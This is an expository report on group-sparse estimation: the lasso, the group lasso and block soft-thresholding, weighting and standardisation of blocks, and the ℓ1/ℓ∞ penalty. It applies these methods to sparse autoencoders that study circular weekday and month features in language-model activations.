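# Group-sparse penalties and block soft-thresholding, from the group lasso to subspace-valued autoencoder latents

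## Sparse estimation, blocks of coefficients and sparse autoencoders

Group-sparse estimation methods fit models whose many coefficients fall into known blocks. They keep or drop each block as a whole, setting most blocks to exactly zero. Statisticians use them to choose variables in regression, and engineers use them to recover signals from few measurements. More recently, researchers have used them to study the inner workings of neural networks, where a block stands for one concept that a network represents along several dimensions.

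### The linear model and the lasso

All these uses start from the linear model:

y = Az + noise

Here y is a vector of observed numbers, A is a matrix, and z holds the unknown coefficients, one for each column of A. In regression, each row of A is a case (a patient, say), each column is a measured variable, and z_j is the effect of variable j on the outcome y. In signal coding, y is a single signal, such as a patch of an image, the columns of A are a dictionary of elementary patterns, and z holds the weight of each pattern in the signal. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, divides the field similarly, into compressed sensing, which recovers signals from few measurements, and the selection of variables in statistical models.

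In regression, the matrix A is part of the data, but in sparse coding the researcher often has to learn it. Olshausen and Field (1996) learned a dictionary from natural images, asking only that few coefficients be active at a time, and its elements resembled the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces today's dictionaries of neural-network activations back to that experiment.

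When A has more columns than rows, infinitely many z can fit y equally well, and some further preference has to choose among them. Sparsity is such a preference: take a z with few non-zero entries. Penalising the number of non-zeros directly leads to a hard combinatorial search. The usual way out, as Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, explain, is to penalise the sum of absolute values instead. That sum is the ℓ1 norm, ‖z‖₁, and it makes the problem convex. With squared error it gives the lasso:

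minimise over z: ½‖y − Az‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length and λ is the weight of the penalty.

A single coefficient is enough to show what the ℓ1 term does. Suppose the data alone would put the coefficient at u. The problem becomes

minimise over z: ½(u − z)² + θ|z|

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so it has no derivative there. A subgradient fills the gap. It is the slope of a straight line that touches a convex function at one point and never rises above it: s is a subgradient of g at z if g(z′) ≥ g(z) + s(z′ − z) for every z′. To the right of zero the only subgradient of |z| is +1, and to the left it is −1. At zero itself every number from −1 to 1 qualifies. A convex function reaches its minimum exactly where zero is one of its subgradients, which here means u − z = θs. There are three cases:

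- If z is positive, then s = 1 and z = u − θ, which is possible only when u > θ.
- If z is negative, then s = −1 and z = u + θ, which is possible only when u < −θ.
- If z is zero, then u = θs for some s between −1 and 1, which means |u| ≤ θ.

The solution is scalar soft-thresholding, z = sign(u) · max(|u| − θ, 0). At a threshold of 2, an input of 5 becomes 3 and an input of 1.5 becomes 0. Shrinking 5 to 3 lowers the objective from 10, all of it penalty, to 8, of which 2 is misfit and 6 is penalty. The penalty θ|z| produces exact zeros because it has a kink at zero. A squared penalty, ½θz², is flat there and gives u/(1 + θ) instead, so 1.5 becomes 0.5 and no non-zero input becomes zero.

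The same construction works for whole vectors and other penalties. The proximal operator of a penalty Ω maps a vector u to the z that minimises half the squared distance to u plus the penalty on z:

prox(u) = the z that minimises ½‖u − z‖₂² + λΩ(z)

The proximal operator of a penalty takes a vector u and returns a vector that trades off closeness to u against the size of the penalty. Moreau introduced it in 1962 to generalise projection onto a convex set, according to *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010). For the ℓ1 norm, it soft-thresholds each coordinate separately. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) cites Donoho and Johnstone's 1995 work for this rule.

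If the columns of A are orthonormal, this operator solves the lasso in one step, by soft-thresholding every entry of u = Aᵀy at λ. Otherwise the coefficients interact, and Bach and colleagues derive the condition that a solution must satisfy. In the scaling used here, the inner product of column j with the residual y − Az equals λ times the sign of z_j wherever z_j is non-zero, and lies between −λ and λ wherever z_j is zero, which means variable j is left out of the model.

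### Why coefficients come in blocks

The lasso selects coefficients individually, but often they should be selected in groups. Bach and colleagues give the example of a symptom graded by severity. Because the grades may not be evenly spaced, the analyst represents them with several binary "dummy" variables. The lasso may keep one of these and drop its neighbour, although the analyst wanted to know whether severity matters at all. The selection can also depend on how the analyst codes the grades.

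Blocks also arise when several regressions share their variables, a setting known as multi-task learning. If five hospitals each fit a model to the same kinds of measurements, blood pressure has five coefficients, one per hospital. Treating these coefficients as a block means that blood pressure is selected for all five models or for none.

For neural networks, the most important kind of block consists of the coordinates of one subspace, such as a plane inside a space of thousands of dimensions. Fel and colleagues point out that the same point in the plane has different coordinates when the axes are rotated, so a penalty on the point itself should not depend on the axes. The ℓ1 norm does depend on them. A vector of length 5 lying along one axis has an ℓ1 norm of 5, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the norm to about 7.07. Soft-thresholding each coordinate at 2 shortens the vector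 to length 3 in the first case and to about 2.17 in the second. It can also change the vector's direction. For example, (4, 3) becomes (2, 1), which points about ten degrees away from the original. This alters the meaning if the direction within the plane carries it. The group lasso avoids these problems by penalising the Euclidean length of each block, the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty of the next section.

### Sparse autoencoders

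A language model turns each piece of text into a series of long vectors, its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a one-hidden-layer network that researchers train to rebuild such activations from a few active units, called latents. Write y for the activation. The encoder computes a vector of pre-activations, a gate turns that vector into a sparse code, and the decoder rebuilds the activation:

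u = Wy + c,  z = gate(u),  ŷ = Az + d

where c and d are constant offsets. The decoder is the linear model again, with the activation as the signal and one dictionary column for each latent. The lasso solves a fresh minimisation for every signal, whereas the encoder produces its code in a single pass. The dictionary is usually much wider than the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4. Width is necessary if the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, because methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note.

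Three gates are common. The last column applies each to the pre-activations (5, 2.5, 1.5, −3).

| Gate | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative values to zero and keep the rest | (5, 2.5, 1.5, 0) |
| JumpReLU, θ = 2 | Set values below θ to zero and keep the rest | (5, 2.5, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | Keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero | (5, 0, 0, 0) |

The ReLU gate is closer to soft-thresholding than it appears in the table. If training lowers the encoder's offset by 2, the code becomes (3, 0.5, 0, 0), the same result as soft-thresholding positive inputs at 2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to motivate JumpReLU. With a plain ReLU, a lower offset removes false activations but also understates every latent that remains active. JumpReLU has a separate threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

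The training objectives differ too. The standard ReLU autoencoder adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared reconstruction error, so its loss looks like the lasso's. TopK needs no penalty because its gate fixes the number of active latents, while JumpReLU penalizes that number. An ℓ1 penalty also requires a constraint on the decoder, usually that its columns have unit length. Without one, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the codes and enlarging the columns.

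### Weekdays and months on a circle

An ordinary SAE gives each latent one direction and one number, which suits a concept that varies only in degree. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found concepts with more structure. They clustered SAE decoder columns by similarity, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle in calendar order.

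A point on a circle needs two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Engels and colleagues wanted to rule out pairs of ordinary features that happen to appear together, so they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They based two scores on this definition. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the weekday cluster ranked ninth and the month cluster 28th on the combined scores.

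They also tested whether models use the circles, with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation at the day or month word to another position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day or month.

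An SAE with one direction per latent could represent such a circle with two signed coordinates, but both would usually be active, and a single active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Engels and colleagues therefore expected many latents, each covering part of the circle. With evenly spaced directions and one active latent at a time, keeping the error below a tenth of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below a hundredth takes 315.

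Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a feature fills out part of a b-dimensional subspace and fewer than b latents may be active, the number of directions needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. They also prove that under an ℓ1 penalty with ideal codes, extra directions lower the loss even when the dictionary already contains a basis of the subspace, though this proof does not cover TopK. In Mistral 7B they found 77 latents that responded to names of months, and the 12 strongest accounted for only 28% of the set's activation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, saw similar fragmentation for other curved concepts. Their SAEs mixed using one small group of latents for the whole shape with dividing it into patches,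 without doing either cleanly and with much redundancy.

Later work limits what we can conclude from the weekday circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and only later converting 14 into February, rather than by turning around a circle. The circle is still present at the word for the month, so it seems to store the input to the calculation rather than perform it.

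The other finding bears more directly on blocks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little evidence that the positions between neighbouring days mean anything in the same model. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Prompts that left it unclear which of two days was meant mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. Gupta et al. conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle.

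If so, weekdays are a weaker argument for blocks than they first appear. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem requires points that fill out part of a plane, which seven points do not, and seven ordinary latents could represent the days well. Those latents would lose the order of the days and the fact that they share a plane. The argument is stronger for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. The origin of such circles is also disputed. Shi and colleagues note that correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle when squeezed into too few dimensions.

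The alternative is to give a latent several coordinates. Fel and colleagues model an activation as a sum over a few active blocks, y = Σ A_g z_g + noise, where the columns of A_g span the subspace of block g and z_g gives the position inside it. An encoder for this model has to determine which blocks are active and where the activation lies within each one. Fel and colleagues argue that sparsity should apply only to the choice of blocks, and that the coordinates inside an active block should be free to vary. Whether a method keeps these two tasks separate depends on its penalty or gate. The rest of this report covers what makes a whole block zero under each choice and what happens to the blocks that stay nonzero.

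## The ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty and the block soft-threshold

The group lasso replaces the absolute values in the lasso's penalty with the Euclidean lengths of whole blocks. Write z_g for the coefficients of block g and A_g for the matching columns of A. The problem is then

minimise over z: ½‖y − Σ A_g z_g‖₂² + λ Σ w_g‖z_g‖₂

where both sums run over the G blocks and w_g is a fixed positive weight, usually the square root of the block's size. If every block holds one coefficient and every weight is 1, this is the lasso again.

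The name and the usual form come from Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*. They had in mind the analysis of variance, where several dummy variables represent each factor, as in the severity example, and additive models, where several basis functions represent the curved effect of one variable, such as age. In both cases the analyst wants to choose among factors, because a hospital that drops one of three dummy variables still has to record the symptom. Yuan and Lin observed that the lasso tends to choose by the strength of single columns, so it often keeps more factors than necessary.

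Yuan and Lin credit the objective to Bakin's 1999 thesis, *Adaptive regression and model selection in data mining problems*. Bakin called the method Probing Least Absolute Squares Modelling and intended it for selecting groups of basis functions in very large data sets. Bakin set an upper bound on the group measure instead of adding it to the loss. The choice matters little because, as Bach and colleagues explain, under weak conditions the two versions have the same set of solutions as the bound and λ vary. In signal processing, Antoniadis and Fan studied a similar idea in 2001, with rules for shrinking wavelet coefficients in blocks, according to Huang, Breheny and Ma (2012) in *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models*.

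### Why a block vanishes whole

A penalty like this one produces exact zeros where it has a kink. The Euclidean length ‖z_g‖ has a kink only at the block's origin, where all its coordinates are zero. Everywhere else it is smooth, with gradient z_g/‖z_g‖, the unit vector in the direction of z_g. A single coordinate can therefore pass through zero without a jump in the gradient, as long as another coordinate of the block is non-zero. At the point (3, 0), for example, the length has slope 0 in the second coordinate, while the ℓ1 norm has a kink because its slope in that coordinate jumps from −1 to 1.

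The same fact has a geometric form. Take three coefficients, with the first two in one block and the third on its own, and consider all points whose penalty is at most 1:

√(z₁² + z₂²) + |z₃| ≤ 1

This solid is two cones joined at their bases. Its two tips lie at z₃ = ±1, where the first block is zero, and its sharp rim is the circle where z₃ is zero. Solutions of the constrained problem tend to lie on the tips or the rim. Because the rim is round, no direction within the first block is more likely than another. The corresponding solid for the ℓ1 norm is an octahedron, with corners on the axes.

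A block that stays in the model is therefore dense, meaning that all its coefficients are non-zero (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010, *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*). The data can put a coefficient at exactly zero by coincidence, but with continuous noise this practically never happens.

### When a block is zero

To turn the picture into a test, we need the subgradients of the Euclidean length at the origin. A vector s is a subgradient there if ‖z‖ ≥ sᵀz for every z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this holds whenever ‖s‖ ≤ 1. If ‖s‖ > 1, it fails at z = s, because sᵀs = ‖s‖² > ‖s‖. So the subgradients at the origin form the closed unit ball, just as those of the absolute value at 0 form the interval [−1, 1].

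Now let r = y − Az be the residual. At a minimum, zero must be a subgradient of the whole objective, which gives one condition per block:

- If z_g is non-zero, then A_gᵀr = λw_g · z_g/‖z_g‖.
- If z_g is zero, then ‖A_gᵀr‖ ≤ λw_g.

The vector A_gᵀr contains the inner products of the block's columns with the residual, loosely called the block's correlation with the residual. For an active block, this vector has length exactly λw_g and points in the same direction as the block's coefficients. For an inactive block, its length is at most λw_g and it can point in any direction. Because the objective is convex, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for a minimum. Huang and colleagues note that several z can reach the same minimum when ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

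To decide the fate of one block, hold the others fixed and remove its contribution from the fit. Write r₋g for the residual that remains, y minus the contributions of all the other blocks. Then z_g is zero exactly when

‖A_gᵀr₋g‖ ≤ λw_g

When every block is zero, the residual is y. The solution therefore has every block at zero once λ reaches the largest value of ‖A_gᵀy‖/w_g over the groups g. This is a special case of a result that Bach and colleagues give for any norm.

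The test depends on the block's columns jointly. Suppose a block has four columns, each with an inner product of 0.9 with the residual, and λ is 1. The lasso would leave out all four. The vector of the four inner products has length 1.8, so a group lasso includes the block if its weight is 1 but leaves it out if its weight is √4 = 2.

### Deriving the threshold

The size of a surviving block is simplest to find when its columns are orthonormal, meaning that A_gᵀA_g is the identity matrix. Set u_g = A_gᵀr₋g, the coefficients that least squares would give the block if the others stayed fixed. Up to a constant, the squared error is then ½‖u_g − z_g‖², and the problem for this block becomes, without the subscripts,

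minimise over z: ½‖u − z‖₂² + θ‖z‖₂, with θ = λw_g

This is the proximal operator of the Euclidean length. Its optimality condition is u − z = θs, where s is a subgradient of the length at z.

If z is zero, then u = θs for some s no longer than 1, which is possible exactly when ‖u‖ ≤ θ. If z is non-zero, then s = z/‖z‖ and

u = z + θ z/‖z‖ = (1 + θ/‖z‖) z

So u is a positive multiple of z, and the two point the same way. Taking lengths on both sides gives ‖u‖ = ‖z‖ + θ, or ‖z‖ = ‖u‖ − θ, which requires ‖u‖ > θ. A vector with the direction of u and length ‖u‖ − θ is (1 − θ/‖u‖)u. One formula covers both cases:

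z = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) u

This operation is block soft-thresholding. Huang and colleagues describe it as scalar soft-thresholding applied to a vector's length, leaving its direction unchanged. Fel and colleagues use it as the activation function of one of their autoencoders.

Take u = (3, 4) and θ = 2. The length of u is 5, so the multiplier is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and the result is (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. The objective falls from 10 at u to 8 at the result, as it did for the single number 5. Soft-thresholding each coordinate at 2 instead gives (1, 2), which changes the vector's direction.

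| Input u | Block soft-threshold, θ = 2 | Each coordinate soft-thresholded at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1.8, 2.4) | (1, 2) |
| (5, 0.5) | (3.01, 0.30) | (3, 0) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, the weak coordinate stays in the model because its block is long enough. In the third row, neither coordinate reaches 2, but their joint length is 2.12.

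Bach and colleagues prove a general identity that explains why block soft-thresholding keeps the direction of u while entrywise soft-thresholding changes it. The proximal operator of θ times a norm subtracts from u its projection onto the ball of radius θ in the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so for a block of two with θ = 2 the ball is a disc of radius 2. The point of the disc nearest to u = (3, 4) is (1.2, 1.6), which lies on the line from the origin to u, and subtracting it leaves (1.8, 2.4). For the ℓ1 norm, the dual ball is the square with corners at (±2, ±2). Its nearest point to u is the corner (2, 2), which lies off that line, and subtracting it leaves (1, 2).

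The formula shortens every surviving block by θ, regardless of the block's original length. A later section discusses this bias. If the columns of different blocks are also orthogonal to each other, applying the formula once to each u_g = A_gᵀy solves the entire problem. Otherwise r₋g depends on the other blocks, and Yuan and Lin apply the formula to each block in turn until the coefficients converge.

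The operator keeps the direction of u_g, which can itself change with λ as other blocks enter or leave. Yuan and Lin prove that the solution path, as λ decreases, is piecewise linear only if every block's solution is always a multiple of its ordinary least-squares estimate. That holds when all columns are orthonormal or when each block has one column, but in general the path is curved.

### Weights for blocks of different sizes

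Suppose the blocks differ in size, with b_g coefficients in block g. If y is pure noise with variance σ² and the block's columns are orthonormal, u_g consists of b_g independent noise terms. Its expected squared length is b_gσ², so its length is typically about σ√b_g. A noise block of 16 coefficients is therefore about four times as long as a single noisy coefficient. With equal weights, the large block would enter the model far more easily, although neither contains any signal.

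The usual remedy is to set w_g = √b_g. A block is then zero when ‖A_gᵀr₋g‖/√b_g ≤ λ, where the left side is the root mean square of the block's correlations. The table gives the exact chance that a block of Gaussian noise enters the model, first with the same threshold for all blocks and then with a threshold proportional to √b_g. The two thresholds are equal for blocks of size 4.

| Block size | Typical length of noise | Chance of entering, θ = 4σ | Chance of entering, θ = 2σ√b_g |
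|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 0.006% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 2σ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 4σ | 45% | 0.00001% |

The last column shows that the usual weights overcorrect for block size. They grow in proportion to the typical length of a noise vector, but that length typically varies by less than σ, whatever the block size. Noise is therefore far more likely to exceed twice its typical length in a single coefficient than in a block of 16. At a fixed λ well above σ, false alarms come mostly from the small blocks.

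Yuan and Lin chose these weights so that the results would resemble those of an analysis of variance in a balanced design. In such a design, ‖A_gᵀy‖² is the sum of squares for a factor and b_g is its degrees of freedom, so a factor enters the model when its mean square exceeds λ². The resemblance is only rough because the group lasso uses the same threshold λ² for every group size. The mean-square threshold of the usual 5% test with known noise variance σ² falls from 3.84σ² for one degree of freedom to 2.37σ² for four and 1.64σ² for 16. When all blocks have the same size, as in the autoencoders of Fel and colleagues, the weight is a constant that λ can absorb.

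Pooling a block's coefficients helps when its signal is spread out. Take 1,000 blocks of 16 orthonormal columns, with σ = 1. To let in about one false coefficient out of 16,000, the lasso needs a threshold of 4. To let in about one false block out of 1,000, the group lasso needs a threshold of about 6.3 on the length of u_g. Suppose all 16 true coefficients in one block equal 2. The length of u_g is typically about 8.9, so the group lasso finds the block easily, while the lasso has only about a 2% chance of finding each coefficient. If the block instead has one true coefficient of 5 and 15 zeros, the lasso finds it 84% of the time and the group lasso only about half the time. More generally, Huang and Zhang proved in 2010 that the group lasso beats the lasso when the signal is "strongly group-sparse", given some further conditions on the columns.

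### Rotations, units and correlated columns

Unlike the lasso, the group lasso does not depend on the choice of axes inside a block. For any rotation Q of a block's coordinates, replacing A_g with A_gQᵀ and z_g with Qz_g changes neither the contribution A_gz_g nor the penalty, since ‖Qz_g‖ = ‖z_g‖. Yuan and Lin wanted this property because one factor can be represented by many equally good sets of orthonormal columns, and the choice among them should not change the result.

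Any penalty that depends only on the length of each block is rotation invariant, including one that counts the non-zero blocks, so rotation invariance alone does not select the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty. Fel and colleagues derive the block-counting penalty from their model of activations, and the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm serves as its convex substitute.

The invariance covers only rotations and reflections. If an analyst records a length in metres rather than centimetres, its coefficient and its share of the penalty become 100 times as large, although the predictions stay the same. Dividing a block's columns by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant, so Bach and colleagues can set all weights to 1 when the blocks do not overlap.

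Correlated columns cause a less obvious problem. Without orthonormality, the condition for an active block rearranges to

z_g = (A_gᵀA_g + (λw_g/‖z_g‖) I)⁻¹ A_gᵀr₋g

Friedman and colleagues point out that this has the form of ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, except that the ridge strength depends on the length of the solution. z_g no longer has a simple formula, since ‖z_g‖ appears on both sides, and it generally points in a different direction from A_gᵀr₋g.

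The test for zero changes as well. For example, standardised upper and lower blood pressure might form a block of two unit-length columns with inner product 0.8. Their sum varies a lot between patients and their difference varies little. If λw_g = 1 and the part of the residual that the block could explain lies entirely along the sum, that part must be longer than 0.75 for the block to enter. If it lies along the difference, it must be longer than 2.24, three times as much. An outcome that depends on the gap between the two pressures is therefore harder to detect than one that depends on their overall level, even if the block explains the same amount of variation in each.

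Dummy variables have this problem whenever the categories differ in size. Suppose 90 patients belong to one category and 10 to another, give each category its own column of zeros and ones, and leave out the intercept. Each column's inner product with the residual is the sum of the residuals for the patients in that category. An effect confined to the small category must therefore be three times as many standard errors from zero as an effect confined to the large one to bring the block into the model.

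### Standardising within the block

The remedy is to orthonormalise each block's columns before applying the penalty. If A_g has linearly independent columns, it factors as A_g = Ã_gR_g, where Ã_g has orthonormal columns and R_g is invertible. The analyst solves the group lasso with Ã_g to get coefficients c_g, then converts them back with z_g = R_g⁻¹c_g.

Friedman and colleagues warned in 2010 that this generally does not solve the original problem. The length of c_g equals the length of R_gz_g, which differs from that of z_g unless the columns were orthonormal to begin with. What it does solve is a group lasso with another penalty:

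λ Σ w_g‖A_gz_g‖₂

The two penalties differ because ‖z_g‖ measures a block's coefficients, while ‖A_gz_g‖ measures what the block adds to the fitted values.

In *Standardization and the Group Lasso Penalty*, Simon and Tibshirani (2012), the latter one of the three who had given the warning, argue that the other problem is usually the better one to solve. They observe that Yuan and Lin's penalty seems designed for uncorrelated variables, yet statisticians had adopted it for correlated ones. Their own version, which they call the standardised group lasso, was generally more effective in their tests on real and simulated data. It is also closer to Yuan and Lin's method than applying the penalty to raw columns, since Yuan and Lin assume orthonormal columns throughout and suggest constructing them if necessary.

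Standardising extends the invariance from rotations to every invertible change of coordinates within a block. Units and the coding of categorical variables no longer matter, because ‖A_gz_g‖ depends only on the block's contribution. Huang and colleagues note that for blocks of one column, the method reduces to the familiar practice of scaling each variable by its standard deviation before running the lasso.

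It also simplifies the test for zero. Let P_g be the projection onto the space spanned by the block's columns, so that P_gr₋g is the part of the residual the block could explain. The block is zero exactly when ‖P_gr₋g‖ ≤ λw_g. In the blood-pressure example, the threshold is now 1 in every direction, including the sum and the difference. The classical F-test for adding a group of variables also uses the squared length ‖P_gr₋g‖². Simon and Tibshirani connect their penalty to the uniformly most powerful invariant test for including a group, which is the most powerful test among those whose result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. When the block is nonzero, its contribution to the fit is P_gr₋g shortened by λw_g, so block soft-thresholding is exact but acts on fitted values instead of coefficients.

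The calculation is easy for categorical variables because each patient belongs to one category, so the columns of zeros and ones are already orthogonal. Dividing each column by the square root of its number of patients makes them orthonormal. An effect in the category of 10 patients then has to be as many standard errors from zero as an effect in the category of 90. *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (Detmer and Slawski, 2018) examines this setting and repeats Simon and Tibshirani's point that standardising can improve results substantially.

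However, the ridge effect that standardising removes is sometimes useful. If the difference between two nearly identical measurements is mostly measurement error, extra shrinkage in that direction helps. Without it, converting c_g back to z_g can turn a small contribution to the fit into large coefficients of opposite sign. The problem is worse when a block has as many linearly independent columns as observations, because the block can then fit any residual perfectly and its projection P_g r₋g equals r₋g. For such cases, Simon and Tibshirani propose a variant called the ridged group lasso, which restores some shrinkage inside each block.

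The same issue arises in an autoencoder, where the columns of A_g are decoder directions that training can change. Fixing each direction at unit length, the usual constraint under an ℓ1 penalty, is not enough for a block. If two unit directions have inner product 0.8, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but the first contributes a vector of length 1.90 to the reconstruction and the second a vector of length 0.63. A penalty or gate based on the length of the code is the same for both. The Grassmannian featurizer, one of the designs by Fel and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the directions within each block orthonormal, so that the code and its contribution have the same length.

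Another drawback of orthonormalising is that it mixes the columns of a block, so each new coefficient belongs to a combination of variables. Huang and colleagues therefore restrict it to problems in which only the choice of blocks matters. The mixing does no harm when a block is a set of basis functions, whose individual members mean little. But when a block consists of the genes in one biological pathway, researchers often want to know which genes are involved, and they could not learn this by penalising the new coefficients.

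## The ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty, which caps the largest coefficients in a block

Euclidean length is only one way to measure the size of a block. The ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty uses the largest absolute value among the block's coefficients instead:

λ Σ w_g‖z_g‖_∞, where ‖z_g‖_∞ = max_j |z_gj|

The block (3, −4) has a maximum of 4, a Euclidean length of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.

Turlach, Venables and Wright proposed this approach in 2005 for choosing one set of variables to predict several responses. They had infrared measurements at 770 wavelengths and 14 correlated responses, and wanted a subset of wavelengths that helped predict as many of the responses as possible. Each wavelength has a block of 14 coefficients, one per response. In *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions* (2009), Negahban and Wainwright credit the norm to Turlach and colleagues and to Tropp and colleagues.

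Like the Euclidean length, the maximum has a kink at the block's origin, so whole blocks can vanish. It also has kinks wherever two coefficients tie for the largest magnitude. For three coefficients, with the first two in one block, the points whose penalty is at most 1 satisfy

max(|z₁|, |z₂|) + |z₃| ≤ 1

This solid is two square pyramids joined at their bases. It has the same tips as the double cone of the group lasso, but its rim is a square with corners where |z₁| = |z₂|. Solutions tend to land on those corners, which causes most of the penalty's unusual behavior.

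### Deriving the cap

Suppose again that a block's columns are orthonormal and that least squares would give it the coefficients u. The problem for the block is

minimise over z: ½‖u − z‖₂² + θ‖z‖_∞, with θ = λw_g

The proximal operator of θ times a norm maps u to u minus its projection onto the dual-norm ball of radius θ. *The fastest ℓ1,∞ prox in the west* (Béjar, Dokmanić and Vidal, 2019) derives this identity from Moreau's decomposition theorem.

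The dual norm of a vector v is the largest value that vᵀz can take when the norm of z is at most 1. If no entry of z may exceed 1 in magnitude, that value is ‖v‖₁, which vᵀz reaches when every entry of z is 1 or −1 with the sign of the matching entry of v. The ball is therefore the ℓ1 ball of radius θ. With P for the projection onto it, the solution is

z = u − P(u)

For u = (3, 4) and θ = 2, the ball is a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and the point nearest to u lies on the edge where the coordinates add up to 2. Moving straight towards that edge lowers both coordinates equally. Their sum must fall from 7 to 2, so each loses 2.5. The projection is (0.5, 1.5), and subtracting it from u gives the result, (2.5, 2.5).

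Linehan and Balan (2024), in *Approximation of the Proximal Operator of the ℓ∞ Norm*, reach the same operator by a more direct route. Suppose the largest magnitude in z is to be t. The best z then clips every entry of u to the range from −t to t, and the objective becomes

½ Σ max(|u_j| − t, 0)² + θt

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best cap τ:

Σ max(|u_j| − τ, 0) = θ

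The cap is therefore the value at which the total amount cut off equals θ. In the example, a cap of 2.5 cuts 0.5 from one coefficient and 1.5 from the other. A cap of zero would cut off the whole ℓ1 norm, so the block becomes zero exactly when ‖u‖₁ ≤ θ. For columns that are not orthonormal, the corresponding test is ‖A_gᵀr₋g‖₁ ≤ λw_g.

| Input u | Block soft-threshold, θ = 2 | ℓ∞ proximal operator, θ = 2 |
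|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1.8, 2.4) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| (5, 0.5) | (3.01, 0.30) | (3, 0.5) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1.2, 1.2) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |

### Computing the cap

The equation for τ has no closed-form solution, because the number of coefficients above the cap depends on the cap itself. Sorting solves this:

1. If the magnitudes in u add up to θ or less, return zero.
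2. Otherwise sort them from largest to smallest, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_b, and set s_{b+1} = 0.
3. For m = 1, 2, and so on, compute the cap that would apply if it affected exactly the m largest, τ = (s₁ + … + s_m − θ)/m.
4. Stop at the first m for which τ is at least s_{m+1}, and clip every entry of u at that τ.

For the block (5, 4.5, 1, 0.2) and θ = 2, the first candidate for the cap is 5 − 2 = 3. This is below 4.5, so the cap must affect the second coefficient too. The next candidate is (9.5 − 2)/2 = 3.75, which is above 1, so the result is (3.75, 3.75, 1, 0.2).

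Sorting a block of b coefficients takes on the order of b log b steps. A quicksort-style partial sort takes time proportional to b on average, and Bach and colleagues point to methods that are always linear. Linehan and Balan trained a small neural network to estimate τ without sorting. Block soft-thresholding computes only one length per block, but for small blocks the difference in computing time is minor.

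The penalty is a sum over blocks, so the algorithm treats each block separately. If the analyst instead sets an upper bound on the sum of the maxima, each block still gets a cap, but the caps must add up to the bound. The formulas of Béjar and colleagues imply that every surviving block loses the same total amount, and that a block whose ℓ1 norm is below this amount becomes zero. An earlier method found the solution by sorting the coefficients of all blocks together. The method of Béjar and colleagues adjusts the caps iteratively and can be orders of magnitude faster. *A new Linear Time Bi-level ℓ1,∞ projection* (2024) presents a linear-time variant for making autoencoder networks sparse, rather than for gating their latents.

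### Free growth and forced ties

The penalty on a block depends only on its largest coefficient in magnitude, so the others can grow to the same magnitude without increasing it. Suppose blood pressure has a coefficient of 0.5 in one of five hospitals. Raising the other four from zero to 0.5 increases the ℓ1 norm from 0.5 to 2.5 and the Euclidean length from 0.5 to 1.12, but leaves the maximum at 0.5.

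The subgradients that Negahban and Wainwright give for the norm are zero for every coefficient below the maximum in an active block, so the columns of those coefficients have no remaining correlation with the residual. Least squares would leave each of these coefficients unchanged if the others stayed fixed. The penalty acts only on the coefficients at the maximum, and the absolute correlations of their columns with the residual add up to λw_g.

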